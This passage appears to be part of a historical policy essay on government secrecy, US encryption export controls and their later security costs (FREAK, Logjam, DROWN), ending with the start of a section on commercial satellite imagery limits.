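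In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. Secrecy is part of the reason, but so are material controls, alliances and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and many governments decided they did not want the bomb.

The United States made little effort to measure the contribution of secrecy. Several thousand foreigners had trained in nuclear engineering and related fields at American government facilities, using only unclassified information. GAO's *Difficulties in Determining if Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* (1979) found no accurate way to estimate how much this training had helped anyone towards a weapon. Ten years later GAO reported that the Energy Department had no systematic way of knowing what unclassified weapons-related information risky countries were getting from its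 laboratories. Sandia had a system for tracking direct requests, but Livermore, another weapons laboratory, did not.

### Secrecy and public debate

Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, said they wanted to give citizens the facts needed to judge nuclear policy. Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details of the bomb for that debate. He had a point about that article, but Relyea's complaint is about all Restricted Data, which also includes information about reactors and nuclear fuel.

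Under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, officials who withhold an ordinary secret must check that someone classified it properly. Restricted Data involves no such decision to check. Relyea thinks this secrecy contributed in some cases to incomplete and misleading explanations of the effects of weapons tests and the safety of nuclear plants. Herbert Marks, a former general counsel of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1948 that newspapers printed the commission's press releases with about as much comment as society news. He thought people had come to feel it was wrong even to ask.

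The Manhattan Project told each employee only what the job required, and Quist reports an allegation that this secrecy nearly led to an accidental chain reaction at the Oak Ridge uranium plant.

By 1980 reporters had used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain records of unreliable safety precautions, poor security at power stations and near accidents. Records held by private power companies were harder to get because the Act did not appear to cover those companies, so the born-secret rule accounts for only some of the information that people living near a reactor could not get.

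## How did the United States restrict strong encryption, and why did it stop?

In the late 1970s the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted the government to have power over private cryptography similar to its power over nuclear information under the Atomic Energy Act. Congress would not pass a law granting that power. The government relied instead on export controls, which treated most encryption as a weapon until late 1996 and limited the strength of the encryption that American firms could sell abroad until January 2000.

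### Keys and key length

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the reader needs to unscramble it. If the cipher has no flaw, an eavesdropper can do no better than try one key after another. Engineers measure keys in bits, or binary digits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A three-bit key has eight possible values. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that makes a million guesses a second can try them all in 13 days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, so the same computer would need up to 2,300 years.

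In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a computer scientist in France, found the 40-bit key to a test message from the export version of the Netscape web browser. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, which together tried a little under a million keys a second. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. It used a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 and tried about 90 billion keys a second.

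The times below are for trying every key. On average an attacker finds the right one halfway through.

| Key length | At a million guesses a second | At the speed of the 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 13 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2,300 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 580,000 years | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits | 38 billion years | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | 10 trillion trillion years | 120 million trillion years |

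A long key doesn't protect a message if an enemy intercepts the key on its way to the recipient. Armies could send keys by courier, but a shop can't do that for every customer. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a solution called public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key can open it. Working out the private key from the public one is impractically hard. The private key can also sign a message, so others can check who sent it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into a working system, RSA. British government codebreakers had found the same methods several years earlier, but Britain did not disclose this until 1997.

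### The NSA and the professors, 1975–82

Some people close to the NSA believed that the law already gave it control of cryptography. In 1975 a researcher who worked with the agency told the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, that only the NSA could lawfully fund such work. The House Committee on Government Operations reports that Fred Weingarten, the foundation official in charge, held up new grants while its lawyers looked for such a law, but they found none. In April 1977 two NSA officials told him that a presidential directive gave the agency control. When he said he had already checked, they remarked that they would have to get a law passed. Weingarten agreed to send them grant proposals for comment, but refused to accept secret reviews of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why".

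The NSA approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to a declassified NSA history, quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine, the proposal was worded so generally that the agency "did not spot the threat". Reviewing research in advance is difficult if even the researcher doesn't know what it will produce.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that its articles and conferences on cryptography might break arms export law. He gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* found out where he worked. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

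Hellman and two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at the institute's symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer thought they could do so legally, but warned Hellman that if he were convicted, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer advised against letting the students speak, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. The students stood on stage while Hellman gave their talks, and the government took no action.

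Meyer's reading of the law had some basis, since the arms rules covered "technical data" and treated disclosure to a foreigner as an export. But in May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the rules to stop private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint. They thought a review requirement might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper safeguards. The government kept this opinion from the public until a House subcommittee released it in 1980. In February 1980 the State Department announced that publication inside the United States needed no approval, but it still required approval for conference talks that disclosed technical data to foreigners.

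Admiral Bobby Inman had become director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter. An internal panel gave him the options of doing nothing, seeking a new law or trying voluntary arrangements, but said the damage was already too serious to do nothing. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that Inman first sought a law, but that his bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

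The NSA's secrecy orders on two private inventions in 1978 made the dispute worse. That October Inman gave the first press interview by any NSA director, and in January 1979 he made his case in a public speech. He argued that academics might independently discover and publish how the NSA broke foreign codes, which would lead foreign governments to fix their ciphers. He also argued that academics might publish principles the agency used in its own equipment. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, adds that the government kept cipher machines for decades. Some dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last through 2030, so a single paper could shorten the life of many machines.

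Inman wanted any restriction on publication to cover only a central core of information, and he wanted the government to have to justify it in court and compensate anyone who lost money. Together, these protections were better than those in either the born-secret rule or the Invention Secrecy Act. He told Congress that the government had so far already known of every idea that came from outside it, and that his staff worried more about what the same people might discover in the next ten years. But he couldn't show the public his evidence, so outsiders couldn't check either statement.

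In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a nine-member study group that included the NSA's general counsel. The members had no security clearances. They voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of prior restraint, provisionally accepting without proof that publication could harm national security. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed, and chose a voluntary plan in 1981.

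Under the plan, an author sent a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency promptly returned it with any suggested cuts or delays, and explained them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers could still ignore the outcome. George Davida, who had received one of the 1978 secrecy orders, was the only member of the study group to dissent, because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

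By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. The arrangement suited a field of a few dozen researchers who mostly knew one another. The agency still feared that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, because journals were reviewing papers at the same time. Inman later recalled that the system fell apart after a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in force, but by then it can have had little effect on commercial software.

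In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his research because the NSA wanted to fund them. He refused the NSA's money because he feared the agency would classify his results. The foundation gave him a grant in December, on condition that he report anything that might need classifying and hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated milder ones.

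### Ciphers on the munitions list

The NSA had more success controlling products. The munitions list included "speech scramblers, privacy devices, cryptographic devices" as auxiliary military equipment. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) accept that this made sense after the Second World War, when nearly every buyer was a government. But the State Department kept the entry even as banks and software companies became customers. The entry even covered devices that used the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government recommended to business.

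An exporter applied for a licence to the State Department, which sent the application to the NSA for a technical evaluation and then considered foreign policy. Getting a licence could take weeks or months. Each one covered a particular product and customer, but software firms often sold through dealers who did not know the final buyers or would not name them. The Commerce Department, which licensed dual-use goods, had to consider whether they were available abroad. The arms law did not require this of the State Department, which could block a sale even if the customer could buy the same thing from a Swiss company.

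Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by key length. Diffie and Landau compare this to sorting guns by calibre, but point out that it works badly for ciphers because one strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, that products using either of two approved ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits would get quick export approval. This became the usual export-grade encryption, which was deliberately weakened so that firms could sell it abroad. Many firms sold the weak version at home too, because maintaining two versions was expensive.

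Diffie and Landau estimated that in 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month. That was too weak to protect a company's product plans, but even weak encryption could trouble the NSA if enough people used it. Interception equipment must determine within a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording, which it can't do if it can't read the message. This best explains why officials resisted such modest increases in key length.

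### Pretty Good Privacy

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon reached foreign users over the internet, although it had been posted only on American sites. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years for possible export violations and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason.

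Diffie and Landau suspect that a book was part of the reason. MIT Press had printed the program's entire source code in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government did not try to stop the book, which would have required arguing that it could ban a printed work. Prosecutors may also have doubted that they could prove Zimmermann was the one who exported the program.

### Clipper and key escrow

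In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone with built-in DES encryption. Officials feared a mass market in phones that the police could not tap, and on 16 April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip. The chip used Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA with an 80-bit key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would keep a copy of each chip's own key, split between the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology so that neither could listen in alone. Each call would carry a "law enforcement access field", a block of data that would let officials with legal authority obtain both halves of the key and recover the conversation.

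The government's best argument for Clipper was that it would give the public stronger encryption than most products on the market while preserving court-ordered wiretaps. Outside experts who examined Skipjack, Clipper's cipher, estimated that in 36 years it would be as cheap to break as DES was in 1993. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than DES's, and the estimate follows if the cost of computing halves every 18 months.

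Adoption was voluntary, but the government planned to buy enough devices to shape the market. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by supporters of strong encryption, reports that only two of the 320 public comments were favourable. Critics did not trust the government to hold the keys, and companies did not want to depend on a secret design from a single supplier. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. The government still made the system a federal standard in February 1994.

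A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how to defeat the wiretap. A receiving chip worked only if the access field passed a 16-bit check. A caller could try random fields until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then hold an encrypted conversation that the escrowed keys would not open. Kehl and colleagues call this the final blow to Clipper. The flaw embarrassed the government but probably deterred few customers, since it let users evade the police without exposing them to eavesdroppers. Clipper had already found few buyers.

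The administration then offered to loosen export controls in return for key escrow. In 1995 it proposed to allow exports with 64-bit keys if certified private agents held copies of the keys. In late 1996 it let firms export DES products for two years if they promised to develop systems for recovering keys. Key escrow needed other governments to cooperate, because foreign customers had little reason to buy encryption that the US government could unlock. But the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse the idea in 1997, and the European Commission rejected it.

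The National Research Council, which Congress had asked for a study, also disappointed the administration. Opponents of the controls had expected little from its sixteen-member panel because it included many former officials. Thirteen members received security clearances, so the government could not easily claim that the panel was unaware of the secret arguments. In 1996 the panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and that products with DES should be easy to export.

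### Is a program speech?

In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a textbook on cryptography and a floppy disk containing its source code. Officials said he could export the book freely but needed a licence for the disk. Karn sued, and a judge dismissed his claims in 1996.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it electronically. He argued that source code was speech and that requiring a license to publish it was a prior restraint. He won in federal trial court and again on appeal in the Ninth Circuit in May 1999. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules first and the rehearing never took place. The government thus avoided a higher court's ruling on its power, much as it had in the *Progressive*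 case twenty years earlier. In April 2000 another appeals court, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

### The retreat, 1996–2000

In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Many of the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce too, and the Justice Department gained a say in licensing. In September 1998 the administration allowed freer export of products with 56-bit keys, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit key in 56 hours. By then customers around the world wanted 128-bit keys.

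The administration was still trying to get other countries to adopt similar controls. In 1998 it persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption only with keys of up to 64 bits. But each member could decide how to apply the agreement. In 1999 a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial satellite traffic. European governments that had disagreed about encryption now shared a reason to want it.

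A bill in Congress, the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, would have written looser controls into law. In 1999 it passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was heading for a vote. On 16 September Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself.

The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Retail products, meaning those sold widely and in volume without customisation for each buyer, could go almost anywhere after a single technical review, whatever their key length. If the government did not object within 30 days, the firm could ship. The rules for other products depended more on the customer than on the cipher, and many products that a firm could sell freely to a foreign company still needed a licence for sale to a foreign government. Equipment for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail. People who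 posted free source code online only had to notify the government. In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on encryption trade among its members and several close partners, and on 17 July the United States followed by dropping its licence requirements for exports to the same group.

### What forced the change

Diffie and Landau list the internet first among the reasons for the change. Online commerce created a demand for encryption that politicians couldn't ignore, and the internet made it almost impossible to keep a free program inside one country. They also point to open-source software, which loose groups of programmers in many countries write together, so there is no single manufacturer to license.

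All of this was happening well before 1999, however. PGP had been circulating abroad since the early 1990s, and foreign companies were already selling strong encryption, yet the administration kept proposing new forms of escrow. Bernstein's victory came four months before Gore's announcement and probably helps explain why the administration treated published source code leniently. It does less to explain why the administration also relaxed controls on the finished products that software companies wanted to sell.

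Industry, acting through Congress, probably did most to bring about the 1999 change. The administration gave way when a bill was about to reach the House floor, and by acting first it kept the power to tighten the rules again. Gore was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley. Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain, but the order of events supports their account. Congress may not have been able to force the change, because Clinton had promised a veto and earlier versions of the bill had fallen far short of the votes to override one. Industry's case also depended on the internet, without which few customers would have cared about key length. Foreign governments had the clearest effect in July 2000, when Washington matched the European Union within weeks.

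The government's own position had weakened too. It had publicly defended the controls by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so its proposals increasingly suited police with court orders rather than the NSA, which intercepted foreign messages in bulk. According to Diffie and Landau, the intelligence agencies then lost enthusiasm for the proposals. The armed forces also wanted to buy commercial software because it was cheaper, but it would not be secure enough if export rules kept manufacturers from building in good encryption. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him.

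### France

France restricted the use of encryption at home as well as its export. A decree of 1939 classed cipher equipment as war material, and in principle private citizens could not use it without permission. A law of December 1990 required only a declaration for tools that proved who had sent a message or that nobody had altered it, but tools that hid the content still needed the prime minister's authorisation. In 1996 parliament exempted users who left their keys with an approved third party, a version of the key escrow that the US government was promoting.

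In January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that the government would abandon this approach, and decrees in March raised the limit for free use from 40 bits to 128. France had started with much stricter rules than the United States and loosened them ten months before the United States loosened its own, so American courts and software companies can't fully explain the worldwide relaxation. Electronic commerce and distrust of American eavesdropping also put pressure on the French government. A 2004 law removed all restrictions on using encryption but kept some duties on those who supply, import or export it.

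### What the United States still controls

Encryption designed for military or intelligence use remains on the munitions list. The Commerce Department still controls many commercial products with keys longer than 56 bits, but a standing exception lets companies send most of them to most countries without an individual licence. Makers of consumer products can usually classify their own goods, while the government must review some more sensitive items before export. Companies still generally need a licence to sell powerful network equipment and codebreaking tools to many foreign governments, or to export to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Programmers can publish encryption source code freely, and since 2021 they have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

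## What did the encryption controls gain and cost?

American intelligence officials expected export controls to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad but not to prevent it. According to the National Research Council, they accepted that their ability to read foreign messages would shrink in the long run. Each year of delay let the NSA read or at least sort foreign traffic for another year. Licensing also let the government examine American encryption products in detail before export and influence what firms sold abroad.

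### Evidence of a delay

The controls probably slowed the spread of encryption abroad. The Council judged in 1996 that their effect had been "nontrivial". American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and the rules kept most of their products with strong encryption out of foreign markets. Foreign firms sold separate encryption programs, but very few built encryption into word processors, email or other ordinary software. That mattered because most people use encryption only if it comes with a program they already have. The Council thought that two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, but that 20 million might.

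It also noted two weaknesses in this evidence. Americans rarely used encryption either, although they could legally buy any kind, so some foreigners must have gone without it because they weren't interested. And the major powers designed their own ciphers, which export rules could not restrict. Any gain in intelligence therefore came mainly from smaller governments, companies and individuals who relied on commercial products.

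The government's own assessment is little help in judging what the encryption controls gained. After the Commerce Department took over most encryption licensing in late 1996, its Secretary determined that the control had achieved its purpose, which he defined as denying exports that would harm American interests. By that definition, a control can succeed by blocking sales even if the customers then buy the same thing elsewhere.

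The public does not know how much foreign traffic the NSA could read because of the controls, or what it learned. The Council's panel members who held security clearances concluded that the classified details were not central to the policy debate. The full panel recommended relaxing the controls but not ending them, partly to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust. This suggests the members believed the delay was still useful but would become less so.

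Later accounts, mostly by opponents of the controls, are harsher. Kehl and colleagues see little evidence that the controls achieved their goals. But they write that by the end of the century the controls were "no longer very effective", so the controls may have had some success earlier. The delay seems to have worked best in the early 1990s, before the internet made encryption easier to get and more useful.

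### Counting foreign products

Critics of the controls argued that foreigners could already buy the kinds of products that Americans were forbidden to export. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began counting encryption products in 1993, and by December 1997 it had found 656 foreign ones from 29 countries. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, raised the total to 805 from 35 countries. Britain led with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the products used ciphers stronger than DES, the 56-bit American standard.

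Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey, and two of the survey's five authors worked for a security software company. The survey's count is probably sound, since it lists the products by name. But it drew on the web, trade magazines and mailing lists, so it measured how many products were available, not how many people used them.

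An encryption product could be on sale and still be weak. By 1996 Trusted Information Systems had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the products whose brochures it had collected. The Council's panel read some of those brochures and manuals and found a British program that accepted a key one character long. An Israeli product let the user set the minimum key length to zero and had a "super-password" known to the seller. FAS's *Assessment of the Current and Future International Market for Software Products* reports that the NSA tested 28 foreign programs for a joint study with the Commerce Department and found some less secure than advertised.

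American products were not clearly better than foreign ones. The Council cites a reviewer with no training in cryptography who used common programming tools to open the protected files of four of eight popular American programs in under two hours. By 1999, Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average.

A determined foreign buyer could therefore get adequate encryption by the mid-1990s, but casual users usually could not get it built into familiar software. Foreign firms began to fill that gap. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1998 government advisory committee report on Brokat, a German company that sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. In about four years, Brokat had grown from almost nothing to 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth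 of its revenue, so the controls had helped it win far more business than its encryption sales alone.

### Forecasts of lost sales

The companies that wanted to sell encryption supplied most of the estimates of their losses. In 1993 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said $6–9 billion of American revenue was at risk. Another trade group, the Software Publishers Association, cited a survey that found only $160 million in known losses that year.

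The best-known forecast came from the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies that included IBM and AT&T. In 1995 it estimated that in 2000 American firms would have $3–6 billion of "potential" revenue at risk on encryption products and $30–60 billion on the computer systems sold with them. A newspaper brief that DRG (1996) reposted as *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* left out the qualification and stated that companies "will lose" up to that amount.

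In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a research organisation, forecast that the controls would cost the economy at least $35 billion over five years (Gillogly, 1998, *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*) and as much as $96 billion (McCullagh, 1998, *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*). The main author, Erik Olbeter, called the forecast the first systematic estimate by an organisation outside the industry, though that doesn't show who funded it. It included indirect losses, such as those of companies that avoided cheaper networks over security fears. *Edupage, 21 May 1998*, a news summary forwarded by Metzger (1998), put the institute's figure for companies at only $9 billion. Nobody could check the five-year forecast against events, because the government dropped most of the controls in January 2000.

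The Council could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100. Its estimates ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year for specialised security products to many tens of billions for all products that might contain encryption. A customer might reject a whole office system because one feature was too weak, or never invite an American firm to bid. Customers also had other reasons to buy elsewhere and seldom explained them.

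Lost sales overstate the cost to the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls*, the economic cost is the lost gain from trade, usually a fraction of the value of the sales. The report gives estimates of between $500 million and $14 billion for all American export controls in recent years. The 1998 forecast amounts to $7–19 billion a year for encryption alone. The two calculations cover different things, but the comparison suggests the forecast was too high.

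### Weaker products at home

The export rules also weakened the encryption that Americans used, although no law limited what firms could sell them. Netscape sold a strong version of its browser in shops but offered a weaker one for download, because foreigners could also download it. Far more Americans used the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption, which domestic customers could replace but often would not. One company removed all the cryptography from a product, including features for checking users' identities that it could have exported freely.

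The FBI told the Council that the controls may well have slowed the sale of encryption in the United States. The bureau had reason to welcome this because it worried that encryption would make its wiretaps useless. The controls also left businesses less protected against theft. At a multinational company's support office in China, intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install there because a Chinese company owned the site.

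### How the weak modes came back

The most unexpected cost appeared fifteen years after the controls ended. Web browsers and sites set up secure connections using a protocol, or shared set of rules, now called TLS and originally SSL. In the 1990s, its designers included "export" modes so that American software sold abroad could still connect. When a connection opens, the browser lists the modes it can use and the site's server picks one. The export modes remained after 2000 because some old software still depended on them.

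Some of these modes used RSA, the public-key system, with 512-bit keys. Although these keys were far longer than the 40-bit keys of ordinary export ciphers, an attacker could break one without trying every possible key, by finding the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. By 2015, doing this for a 512-bit number cost little.

Adrian, in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, a 2016 conference talk, set out three attacks that exploited the old modes. The first, FREAK, became public in March 2015. It needed an attacker who could intercept and alter traffic between a browser and a site, and it worked like this:

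1. The browser asks for a connection with strong RSA encryption. The attacker changes the request to one for export RSA.
2. The server still supports the old mode, so it sends a temporary 512-bit key and signs it with its proper long-term key.
3. The browser never asked for a weak key and should refuse it, but a bug in several widely used programs makes it accept.
4. The browser uses the weak key to encrypt the secret from which both computers will derive the keys for the connection.
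5. The attacker breaks the weak key, recovers the secret and can read or change everything that follows. The attacker also forges the final messages in which each computer checks that nobody has tampered with the exchange.

According to *FREAK Attack*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, breaking a key took about seven hours on rented computers and cost about $100. Few connections last that long, so an attacker would do best to break the key in advance, which was possible if the server kept using the same one.

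Logjam, which researchers announced later in 2015, followed the same pattern but attacked Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method by which two computers agree on a secret over a public channel. It uses a large prime number, which export mode limited to 512 bits. The attack needed no browser bug, because a server's reply in export mode looked the same as an ordinary reply. After about a week of computing for a given prime, an attacker could break individual connections that used it in under a minute. Among the million most popular sites, 82 per cent of those with the weak mode used the same prime, which came with the Apache server software, so one week of computing would have been enough to attack most of them.

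DROWN (2016) attacked modern connections without making the two computers fall back to a weak mode. The attacker recorded a connection and sent altered versions of its encrypted secret to any server that used the same RSA key and still accepted SSL 2, a version of the protocol from 1995. In export mode, SSL 2 sent all but 40 bits of each key unencrypted. The server also replied before the other side had proved that it knew the key, so the attacker could search the 40 missing bits and learn something about the original secret from each reply.

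A server that had switched off SSL 2 could still be exposed if it used the same RSA key as a machine that supported SSL 2, often an old mail server. Companies often used one key for several machines, so 22 per cent of web servers with certificates that browsers trust were vulnerable, although only 10 per cent supported SSL 2.

### How many sites were exposed

| Attack | Popular sites at disclosure | Browser-trusted web servers at disclosure | Browser-trusted web servers in 2016 scans |
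|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | about 12% | 37% | 2% |
| Logjam | 8.5% | 3.4% | 1% |
| DROWN | 25% | 22% | 16% |

Most of these figures come from Adrian's scans. The 12 per cent figure comes from Princeton CITP, and the final Logjam figure comes from *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016), the Black Hat conference's summary of the talk.

The 12 and 37 per cent often quoted for FREAK are both correct. The 37 per cent is the share of all web servers that Adrian's team found with a certificate browsers accept, including obscure and neglected ones. The 12 per cent is the share of popular sites, which are probably better maintained. But Logjam and DROWN exposed a larger share of popular sites than of trusted servers as a whole. The last column also covers less than four weeks of repairs for DROWN, against about a year for FREAK.

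FREAK attacks required faulty software on the visitor's side as well as a vulnerable server. When Adrian's team tested 1.2 million page loads at a website about the attack, 18 per cent came from vulnerable software. Visitors to such a site are not typical users, and browser makers were already issuing fixes. Some of the vulnerable visitors used Firefox, whose own code did not have the flaw. They were probably vulnerable because antivirus software intercepted their connections.

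### Export rules or poor maintenance?

There is a good case for blaming server operators. The export modes had served no legal purpose for fifteen years, and version 1.1 of TLS had already dropped them. Between 3 and 10 March 2015, the share of trusted servers that accepted export RSA fell from 37 per cent to 6.5 per cent, so most operators could evidently have removed it years earlier. DROWN relied on a protocol that had other serious faults and whose designers had replaced it in 1996.

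But neglect alone would not have let an attacker force up-to-date software to use encryption from the 1990s. Adrian points out that operators were usually advised to support every mode for compatibility, so many who left the old ones on thought they were following good practice. The export modes also complicated the protocol, which made mistakes in the software more likely. Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before the design of SSL 3 was complete.

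Adrian helped discover all three attacks and used them to argue against new government limits on encryption. Still, his argument holds for FREAK and Logjam, because the attacker needed an export mode to fall back to. It is weaker for DROWN, because SSL 2 was a poor design even without its export ciphers. The controls created the weakness, and poor maintenance largely determined how many sites still had it in 2015. Even the NSA's public website was vulnerable to FREAK. The scans measured exposure, not how often criminals or spies used the attacks.

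### Lost trust

The controls gave customers a reason to suspect any encryption that the American government approved. The Council noted the common argument that the NSA would let a cipher leave the country only if it could break it. The committee that described Brokat's rise also reported that European governments and security companies were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door, a hidden way in for the US government. That was not true of all American encryption, but Washington had made the claim easier to believe by pressing companies to store copies of their customers' keys.

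People had also been suspicious of DES since the 1970s, when the NSA helped revise IBM's design. A congressional review led by Representative Jack Brooks concluded that IBM had made the changes freely, but doubts about the agency's influence on standards continued.

Suspicions about the government's role in encryption were justified in some cases. In 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken commercial encryption, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. The reports drew attention to Dual EC, a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted, and the government's standards institute advised people to stop using it.

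The elliptic-curve standards came under similar suspicion. Elliptic-curve systems are public-key systems based on the mathematics of certain curves, and need much shorter keys than RSA. In a standard adopted in 2000, the government published a set of curves for everyone to use. The NSA had supplied the "seeds", the starting numbers from which anyone could recompute the curves, but did not explain where it got them. Critics feared that it had tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew.

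On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its internal Claude models had traced the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. The model took under half an hour. Human searchers had been following an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The finding makes a deliberate weakness in the curves much less plausible, and the NSA could have prevented much of the suspicion of one by publishing its method in 2000.

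## Did limits on commercial satellite pictures protect anything?

The US government had a much better chance of controlling who sold pictures from space than of controlling encryption programs, which anyone with a modem could copy abroad. An imaging satellite in the 1990s usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars and needed a rocket. The government has licensed American companies to sell satellite pictures since 1993 and has often limited how detailed those pictures can be. The limits on ordinary photographs kept the sharpest ones off the open market for some years, though it is hard to say what that protected. The limits on radar pictures mostly left the market to foreign companies.

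### What a pixel can show

The resolution of a satellite picture is the ground distance that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means more detail. At a resolution of 10 metres, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills less than a tenth of one pixel and is not visible, although a runway or a large factory is easy to see. At 1 metre the car covers about 8 pixels, enough to show that a vehicle is there. At 0.5 metres it covers about 32 pixels, and at 0.3 metres about 90, which is probably enough to tell the windscreen from the roof.

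Ann Florini and Yahya Dehqanzada wrote in "Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1999) that buyers of the new 1-metre-resolution pictures would be able to tell trucks from tanks and see large troop movements. Pictures at 10-metre resolution had given only limited military information.

The United States had known the value of such pictures since its first spy satellites of 1960. The White House's *Foreign Access To Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*, a March 1994 fact sheet, called its reconnaissance satellites among the country's most valuable security assets. Even coarse civilian pictures had military uses, and the Defense Department spent $5–6 million on images from Landsat, the government's civilian satellites, during the Gulf War of 1990–91. When companies asked to sell detailed pictures, officials already knew how much an army could learn from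 space, but not how much a hostile army would gain by buying pictures from a company.

### From Landsat to Ikonos

Congress first tried to create a private industry with the Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984. The act transferred sales of Landsat pictures to a company called EOSAT and set terms for licensing private satellites. But sellers had to offer raw images to every customer on the same terms, and nobody launched a private satellite. EOSAT raised its prices sharply and demand fell. By 1989 pictures from the French SPOT satellites, with a resolution of 10 metres, were outselling Landsat's.

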